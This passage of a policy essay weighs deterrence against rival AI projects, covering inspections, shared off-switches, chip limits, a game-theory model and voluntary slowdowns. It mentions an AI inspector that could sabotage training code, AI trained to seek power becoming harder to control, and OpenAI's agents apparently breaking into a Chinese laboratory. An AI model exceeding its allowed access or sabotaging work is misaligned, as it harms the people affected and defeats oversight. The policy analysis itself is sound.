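The parallel does not hold for spying from inside a network. A satellite cannot damage the silo it photographs, but hackers who can read a training run may also be able to corrupt it. A promise not to interfere with a rival's hackers would require a laboratory to leave any intruders it found in its systems, without knowing whether they were treaty monitors, thieves or saboteurs. A promise not to conceal anything would require the laboratory to weaken the security that protects its models from everyone else.

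A narrower promise might work. The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never brought into force, barred them from encrypting missile test data when this would impede verification. An AI agreement could similarly require developers to leave a few signals readable from outside, such as a data center's power use.

The 1972 agreements also limited things that satellites could count. Missile silos and radars are large and have few other purposes, whereas an intelligence recursion would run on ordinary chips. The precedent therefore suits limits on buildings and hardware better than limits on how the hardware is used. Hendrycks and his coauthors mostly use it this way. Besides citing the missile defense treaty, they compare greater openness about AI projects to the later Open Skies Treaty, which let unarmed aircraft fly over other members' territory.

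### Inspections and shared off-switches

Inspectors could detect activity that satellites miss. Hendrycks and his coauthors describe AI-assisted inspection as speculative but increasingly plausible. An AI would examine the code and commands at a data center and report only whether the site was creating a destabilizing model, whereas human inspectors would inevitably learn something about the developer's methods. If AI inspection worked, it would answer Vaynman and Volpe's objection that checking AI exposes too many secrets.

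Each side would have to trust the AI inspector even though one government had built it and the other controlled the building it worked in. An AI with enough access to read the training code would also be well placed to sabotage it. Inspectors visit declared sites, so governments would still need satellites and spies to search for secret ones.

Anthropic's chief executive reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who have roughly the access of an employee. A laboratory can evidently let outsiders look closely at its work, but a Chinese government inspector, unlike an American evaluator, would not answer to American courts.

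Inspections would make the sabotage threat more credible by reducing false alarms, but less credible if the state gave up its hidden access in exchange for inspections, since inspectors can find a violation but cannot stop it.

Hendrycks and his coauthors also mention joint off-switches, a multilateral counterpart to sabotage. Suppose every large data center had a device that could halt its chips. If either government could use the devices alone, neither would need hackers to stop the other's projects, but each could also halt harmless ones. If both had to agree, a government breaking the agreement would refuse. One compromise would let either side impose a 30-day halt, which a joint commission could extend. A mistaken halt would then delay work by a month, whereas a mistaken missile strike would destroy the chips.

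A switch of this kind does better on the component test than any of the hacking tools, because both sides could examine it and it could not harm an air defense network or a hospital. Its main other military use would be to shut down a rival's AI during a war over something else, which both governments would know when they agreed to it. But a state would have to accept the device in its own data centers, where criminals might also try to trigger it. It also would not stop anyone from using chips hidden elsewhere.

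### Drawing the line at chips and computing power

A state would need less hacking if it drew the red line at something easier to see. MIRI suggests drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which is the approach closest to the 1972 agreements. Analysts could watch construction sites and shipments, and governments could enforce part of the limit by withholding chips through export controls, which require no hacking.

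The rest of the enforcement could be violent. MIRI's essay starts from a 2023 proposal by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. An earlier red line might therefore reduce demand for military AI while increasing reliance on missiles. It might also be less believable, because leaders who would strike a data center that was automating AI research might hesitate to strike one that had only grown too large.

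The limits on these tools would also have to change over time. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without huge data centers, so deterrence is more likely to slow AI than to stop it permanently.

Suppose the number of chips needed to train a given model halves every year, and the limit starts at 100,000 chips. To keep preventing that model, the limit would have to fall to 12,500 after three years and to about 3,100 after five. By then it might apply to many companies with no interest in superintelligence. A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that states that valued stability might agree to keep their computing power centralized and disclose how much they had and where. That would make the limit easier to monitor, but the limit would still have to fall.

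### Whether the build-up would happen anyway

These limits matter less if deterrence adds little military AI. Hendrycks and Khoja write that intelligence agencies and cyber command "do not need much excuse" to target rival AI development.

The build-up so far supports them. Cyber Command's AI program, the Army's AI agents and the National Security Agency's tests of Mythos all went ahead with no public mention of stopping a rival's superintelligence. If Washington rejected MAIM, it would presumably keep all three. They consist mostly of models, analysis software and operators, the components with the most uses beyond deterrence.

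But Hendrycks also coauthored the paper recommending that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects. That advice is needed only if agencies wouldn't build enough on their own, and in that case deterrence adds to militarization. Defenders of the advice could reasonably reply that it is about directing existing hackers toward AI projects, which would require only some specialized code and some new footholds. If that were all it involved, the addition would be small.

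A deterrence policy would probably do more than redirect hackers, for three reasons. First, it would give them a permanent purpose. An agency can let its access to a minor target lapse, but a deterrent must always be ready, so somebody must keep replacing the footholds that the rival removes.

The policy would also support requests to fund Cyber Command's AI program, which the command expects to shrink after fiscal 2027. A standing duty to hold rival AI projects at risk would be a good argument against shrinking the program.

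The third reason, and the most troubling for advocates of restraint, is that a frontier laboratory, unlike most military targets, can defend itself with the world's newest AI. Hackers who must be able to break into the best-defended laboratory will want the strongest model available, and its successor as soon as the laboratory has something better. A policy meant to slow the race to superintelligence would create a government customer for each new frontier model.

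Rivals would also react to an announced American policy of sabotage. Mueller points out that China's leaders may have no interest in sabotaging American AI. They might prefer to let American companies go first and then use the technology better, in which case they would want to copy American models rather than damage them. The announcement could lead China to prepare attacks that it otherwise would not have prepared. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument covers what agencies do by default, not what they would do after a rival announced such a policy.

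Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* that a state relying on its AI to hold off a powerful adversary might train the AI in ways that encourage it to seek power, which would make it harder to control. They concede that nations would train AI to favor their own interests anyway, and that the additional danger is unclear.

### How deterrence could slow a race

Deterrence may be worthwhile even if it adds to militarization, provided it slows the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could do so, at least for a while, giving researchers time to make AI safer.

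The argument starts from the view that two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In its illustration, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They then revise these values to reflect the dangers of a race and the benefits of deterrence and cooperation. Mutual restraint becomes worth 5, racing alone 3 and a mutual race 1, while holding back alone is still worth 0. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters. With the new order, a country does best to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

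Their numbers can still show what deterrence contributes. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one third. Under the original values, holding back is never better.

Suppose the threat of sabotage halves the value of racing alone, from 3 to 1.5. Holding back is then better whenever *p* is above about 22%. A threat too weak to stop a determined racer could therefore still influence a government that is unsure what its rival will do.

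Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hope that deterrence and cooperation would reinforce each other, with deterrence providing time and cooperation making better use of it. But they do not recommend deterrence, because the hostility it creates could prevent cooperation. They are much more confident about cooperation, including agreements that states verify and enforce, perhaps with severe economic sanctions.

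### Hardening and threatened retaliation

A country could instead protect its own AI projects and threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks them. Wildeford and Delaney describe this strategy as the alternative to accepting MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, recommends a version of it for the United States. The government would commit to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if a state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. Officials would follow a detailed, largely classified plan, and the government would publish a short statement that deliberately gives less detail.

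This strategy needs fewer hackers than MAIM. Mueller observes that most measures for protecting AI projects add little to a country's ability to attack, and he unreservedly favors better tools for tracing attacks. Retaliation is harder. A state losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for damage to the leader's, so threatening to respond in kind may not be enough to deter it. A state that expects its attack to go untraced may not fear any response.

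Hardening also deters attacks less well when they are cheap. Mueller notes that deterrence by denial depends on an attack costing something, because a state has little reason not to try a nearly free attack, even one that will probably fail. AI is making hacking much cheaper, so a well-protected laboratory could expect more attempts.

The larger drawback is that hardening restrains saboteurs but not the race itself. Wildeford and Delaney count keeping the option of a decisive American victory as an advantage, but Beijing would see a hardened, secretive American project backed by threats of massive retaliation as an attempt to win one.

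### Restraint without sabotage

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI that would not depend on sabotage. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass people and to require safeguards before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

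Amodei proposes legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and let the government block a dangerous model. The speed limit comes closest to MAIM's red line. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly better model, a company could not use it to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version voluntarily.

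*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. A 14-day waiting period would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept the rule throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the two-month figure rests on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement. Still, two weeks is close to the 16-day delay from repeated sabotage in the earlier invented example, and a waiting period needs no hackers and destroys nothing.

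Both delays are shorter than the six months that Delaney counts as success for sabotage. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so American rules alone cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown.

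Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for that purpose. Withholding chips is much less violent than sabotage, though Beijing would hardly see it as mutual restraint.

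Hendrycks and his coauthors would object that none of this binds a rival. Their paper predicts that states will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives them some support by acknowledging that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. The proposed measure would not help a suspicious government either, because outsiders cannot measure a secret model's perplexity.

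Governments have made modest progress. In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Days later, six American companies signed a White House accord that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary safety commitments. President Trump then rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

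Amodei also praises White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory in July, Washington could have used such a line to explain the accident, but only after OpenAI realized that the agents were its own.
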